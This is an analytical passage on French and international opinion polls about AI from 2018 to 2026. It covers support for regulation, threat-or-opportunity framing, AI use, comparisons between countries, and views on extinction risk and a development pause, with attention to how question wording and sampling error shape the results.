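The four-statement question in the same survey comes closer to measuring support. Just over half (52%) wanted the EU to treat AI as an important issue while regulating it strictly, and another 13% wanted the EU to slow AI down. Only 11% chose massive investment with flexible rules. The remaining 24% thought AI should be one tool among others and not an absolute priority, which doesn't show what they thought about regulation. The 52% is also an imperfect measure, because the statement combined strict regulation with treating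 AI as important, and people who wanted strict rules but found AI unimportant had no statement that fitted.

Even among regular AI users, 51% chose strict regulation, while 29% preferred flexible rules. Non-users were less likely to choose strict regulation (41%), mainly because 28% wanted to slow AI down instead. Respondents were more divided over the level at which France should mainly regulate digital issues, with 41% choosing the EU, 33% the national level and 26% the world.

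The most direct question on state rules came two years earlier, when the polling institute Ifop surveyed 1,008 adults for the consultancy Talan on 2 and 3 May 2023. In Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023), 68% of respondents favoured binding state rules on the use of generative AI (25% of all respondents strongly) and 32% were against. Ifop seems to have dropped the question by its *Baromètre 2024 « Les Français et les IA génératives »* (2025), conducted in March 2025, so there is no later figure to compare with the 68%.

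Much of the opposition to binding rules may not have reflected a real objection. Ifop offered no "don't know" option, and 29% of respondents had never heard of generative AI before the questionnaire explained it. Among them, 52% opposed binding rules, compared with 24% of those who had heard of it. Respondents who had never heard of the technology accounted for about 15 of the 32 percentage points of opposition. Some may have seen no reason to regulate something unfamiliar, and others may have disliked the whole subject. Among those who had heard of generative AI, users and non-users favoured binding rules at nearly the same rate (77% and 76%).

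In the same poll, 51% thought the French state should give more support to companies developing generative AI, so at least 19% wanted both binding rules and more support for the industry. Elabe returned to the relationship between regulation and innovation in 2026.

Young adults' answers show how much the wording mattered. In the Ifop poll, only 58% of those aged 18 to 24 favoured binding rules, the lowest share of any age group. Barely two weeks earlier, 91% of the same age group had chosen regulation in the Cluster17 poll, the highest share. Ifop probably had only about 100 respondents of that age, but sampling error alone can't explain a 33-point gap. Cluster17 offered regulation as the moderate choice between complete freedom and a ban. Ifop asked people to accept or reject rules it described as binding, which is harder to agree to for someone who uses ChatGPT and doesn't want to lose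 it.

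## Elabe in June 2026, the trend since 2023, and other countries

By June 2026, nearly two-thirds of French adults used AI tools, but a small majority still saw AI mainly as a threat. Elabe surveyed 1,503 adults in metropolitan France on 1 and 2 June for the Hauts-de-France region. It found that 54% saw AI as first of all a threat and 45% as first of all an opportunity, as Xinhua's Paris correspondent 罗 (2026) reported in *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显*. The margin of error is about 2.5 points for the 54% figure and about 5 points for the 9-point lead. The poll therefore narrowly supports the headline of Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026), that AI remains a "threat" for the majority.

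According to Xinhua, 65% of respondents used AI tools, and 42% used them at least once a week, including 16% who used them every day. That leaves 23% who used them less than once a week. Use was far more common among people aged 18 to 34 (87%) than among those over 50 (54%), and among managers and professionals (86%) than among manual workers (56%). The gap between large cities (71%) and rural areas (57%) was smaller and may partly reflect where young people and managers live.

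Elabe published the results on 12 June, the day of an AI summit that the region organised in Lille. Lille Métropole, the authority for the Lille area, also announced a week-long AI festival across the region. There is little reason to suspect the sponsor of steering the question on which a majority saw a threat, because that result is poor publicity for an AI festival. The sponsor promotes AI and has an obvious use for some of the other findings, such as the 68% who expected mastery of AI to become a central skill and the 75% who wanted schools to teach pupils about its limits and biases.

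On regulation, 46% wanted a strong framework even if it slowed innovation, and 43% preferred rules that kept a balance with innovation. The difference is within the margin of error of about 5 points. In total, 89% wanted some kind of rules, in line with the high support in earlier polls. The 46% is more informative than the total, because those respondents accepted slower innovation when they could have chosen "balance", a word few people object to.

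### Has the public become more worried?

Elabe's 54% is almost the same as the 53% who chose "threat" in Odoxa's poll of early 2023. Odoxa's sample size is uncertain, but if it was about 1,000, the margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,503).

The first fraction is 0.000249 and the second is 0.000165. Their sum is 0.000414, which has a square root of 0.0203. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.04, or 4 points. The observed change is a 1-point rise, so the true change could be anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise. The two polls rule out a large shift if the institutes asked much the same question, but they are too imprecise to detect a small one.

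The share of people aged 12 and over who used generative AI rose from 20% in 2023 to 33% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, according to Arcep. Elabe's 65% for 2026 is not strictly comparable, because it covers only adults and includes AI tools in general, but use is clearly rising.

This fits poorly with the idea that people come to like AI by using it. In the Harris Interactive survey of June 2023, the share who saw AI as an opportunity for the world of work was about 31 points higher among people who had used AI at work than among those who had not. If using AI caused the whole gap, and the share of users then rose by 45 points, from 20% to 65%, the national share seeing an opportunity should have risen by about 0.45 × 31, or 14 points. It went from 46% in Odoxa's poll to 45% in Elabe's.

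The calculation is rough because it applies a gap measured on work to AI in general, but it suggests that much of the original gap existed because enthusiasts started using AI first. Alternatively, using AI may have won people over while something else, such as news about layoffs or fake videos, put them off by about as much. The national totals would look the same in both cases.

Other polls cast serious doubt on the idea that the French used to like AI and now fear it. This apparent reversal comes from comparing the Elabe result with a January 2018 poll by the polling institute CSA, which asked about AI in daily life. In that poll, 54% saw an opportunity, 26% a threat and 20% neither.

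| Survey | Base | Subject | Middle answer offered | Threat (%) | Opportunity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, January 2018 | French public | Daily life | "Neither" | 26 | 54 |
| Odoxa, early 2023 | French public | AI in general | Almost certainly none | 53 | 46 |
| Toluna Harris, June 2023 | People aged 18 to 65 | World of work | "Neither" | 51 | 37 |
| Cluster17, February 2025 | French public | AI in general | "Neither" | 25 | 49 |
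| Elabe, June 2026 | Adults | AI in general | Almost certainly none | 54 | 45 |
| Le Laboratoire de la République, July 2026 | French public | Democracy | "Both" | 40 | 5 |

Cluster17 asked respondents to choose between "progress" and "a threat", while Toluna Harris used the word "danger" and Le Laboratoire de la République used "risk". The entry for Elabe is inferred from its two shares, which add up to 99%, as Odoxa's did.

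The share of people who see AI as a threat, either in daily life or in general, barely changed between polls with similar answer options. It was 26% in 2018 and 25% in 2025 when respondents could answer "neither", and 53% in 2023 and 54% in 2026 when they had to choose. The table shows the share doubling between 2018 and 2023, halving by 2025 and doubling again by 2026, probably because the answer options differed rather than because opinion swung that much.

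The missing "neither" option doesn't explain the whole difference between 2018 and 2023. Even if all 20% who chose "neither" in the CSA poll had chosen "threat" instead, the total would have been 46%, still 7 points below Odoxa's figure. Some of the remainder may be a real increase in worry. Some probably comes from the question's subject, since a question about daily life makes people think of satnavs and voice assistants more than mass unemployment. Odoxa had also found that AI frightened 47% of the French in 2017, which suggests that unease was already widespread when CSA did its interviews.

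The subject of a poll question can affect the result as much as the answer options do. In a June 2023 Toluna Harris poll, 51% of respondents saw AI as a danger for the world of work, even though they could answer "neither".

Unlike "neither", the answer "both" seems to take support mainly from the optimistic answer. In the July 2026 poll on democracy, only 5% saw AI purely as an opportunity to improve democratic debate. When Cluster17 offered "both progress and a danger" in April 2023, only 8% chose progress alone. People who like AI may be more willing to mention its dangers than people who fear it are to mention its benefits. Two polls on different subjects are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a good reason not to quote the 5% as the share of French people who are optimistic about AI.

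Le Laboratoire de la République found a similar pattern when it asked about AI-made campaign posters. Only 7% accepted them without restriction, but another 40% accepted them if they were labelled as AI-made, a condition that a yes-or-no question would not have captured.

### A series with the same wording

Ifop avoided most of these problems in its surveys for the consultancy Talan by repeating its question. The share of respondents worried about generative AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. If both samples had about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the 9-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. This rise is the best evidence that the French became more worried after ChatGPT appeared, though it covers only the early part of the period.

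Worry can rise while answers to a threat-or-opportunity question stay flat, because a forced choice registers a change only when someone switches from one answer to the other. Someone who thought AI was a clear opportunity in 2023, and a year later thought it an opportunity with worrying side effects, would have raised Ifop's figure for worry without changing Odoxa's figure for opportunity. If 78% are worried and 45% see mainly an opportunity, at least 23% hold both views, assuming the two figures describe the same public at about the same time.

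Some commentators see a broader and more recent turn against AI. Putois (2026), in *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, uses a seven-country poll by the communications consultancy FGS Global to argue that AI is losing world opinion and that public rejection of it is taking root. The Ifop series fits that argument better than the forced-choice polls do. The share of French people who call AI mainly a threat does not show a collapse in opinion between early 2023 and mid-2026.

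### France and its neighbours

Changing a question's wording can double the share of respondents who see AI as a threat, so figures from different national polls are very weak evidence of differences between countries. The useful comparisons come from surveys that used the same questions in every country.

The French are like other Europeans in wanting regulation. For its *European Political Monthly*, published after the Paris summit of February 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether effective regulation or encouraging development was more important. Between 55% and 73% in each country chose regulation. At the summit, by contrast, European leaders had emphasised investment and lighter rules.

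Many people in several other European countries are undecided about AI too. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, describes a nine-country survey by Mandate in which between 41% and 45% of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Polls that force a choice don't show this group, which helps explain how the same public can look evenly split in one poll and largely indifferent in another.

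In the Mandate survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harmed society, compared with an average of 35% across several continental European countries. The figure for France alone could be higher or lower. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries, so nothing specific to France is needed to explain the gap between men and women in the French polls. Dessewffy suggests that women may be more negative because they suffer most from deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment.

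Surveys can differ in method between countries even when the questions are identical. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone in France and most other rich countries, but face to face in India, Indonesia and Brazil. People may answer differently in person than by telephone, so comparisons between France and Germany are safer than those between France and India. The countries surveyed can also change from year to year. Google's survey with Ipsos covered 17 countries in 2023, according to Ipsos (2024), and 21 in 2024, according to Ipsos (2025). A change in the overall average between those two years could come entirely from the change in countries.

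### Extinction and a pause

In September 2026, a majority in France thought that advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Public First poll for Politico in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. Only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less likely to see such a risk (Loupia, 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*).

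Public First surveyed 2,094 adults in France and 2,064 in the United States online from 13 to 15 September. The French results below come from Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, and the American ones from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Answer | France (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk almost certain to come true | 12.2 | 17 |
| Significant risk | 23.5 | 20 |
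| Moderate risk | 26.6 | 26 |
| At least a moderate risk (total) | 62.3 | 63 |
| Pause the development of advanced AI | 48.3 | 48 |
| Continue development | 33.4 | 31 |
| Warnings from AI insiders are sincere | 49.2 | About 50 |
| The warnings are marketing | 25.4 | 26 |

The two countries' totals, 62.3% and 63%, are statistically indistinguishable, since the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Americans were 5 points more likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, a difference larger than the margin of about 2 points. Americans are more inclined than continental Europeans to say that AI is already doing harm, but the French seem nearly as worried as Americans about the worst case.

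It is harder to say how worried people are, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning when the outcome is human extinction. One person might use it for a 2% chance and another for 30%. The 35.7% who called the risk significant or almost certain are a better measure of serious alarm. Only 6.3% ruled out any danger.

The timing may have raised these figures. The researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic five days before the interviews began, saying that AI development was out of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown at around the same time, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. An earlier poll with the same question could have shown how much of the worry was new, but the four French institutes' main surveys of 2023 to 2025 focused on jobs, trust, information and regulation, and none of their prominent findings concerns extinction.

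Different answer options probably explain most of the gap between the 48.3% in favour of a pause and the 5% who wanted to prevent the development of AI in Cluster17's poll of February 2025. Cluster17 also offered regulation, which 74% chose. Public First made people choose between pausing and continuing, so those who wanted AI to develop under strict rules had to choose one of these or give no opinion. A pause is also milder than prevention, and Public First's question covered only the most advanced models.

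Young adults are again an exception to the link between use and enthusiasm. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, but 55.3% wanted a pause, more than in any other age group. Someone can use ChatGPT for an essay without wanting a much more powerful successor. Young adults will also be the ones looking for work if AI takes over entry-level jobs, though Levy does not report why they wanted a pause.

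Party differences were modest, at about 7 points. A pause was supported by 55.8% of voters for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% of those for President Macron's Ensemble and 48.4% of those for the Rassemblement national. In the United States, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters, a gap of 14 points. This is consistent with Dessewffy's view that left-wing hostility to AI is more Anglo-American than European, although in France, too, left-wing voters were the most likely to want a pause.

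The French were much less sure when caution meant losing ground to other countries. To have safer and more responsible AI, 42.6% would accept France falling behind and 40.2% would not, a difference within the margin of error of about 4 points. In the United Kingdom and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind. Concern about dependence on foreign powers, which Toluna Harris found in June 2023, may explain some of the French reluctance. This reluctance was strongest among men, 50.3% of whom would not accept France falling behind, compared with 31% of women.
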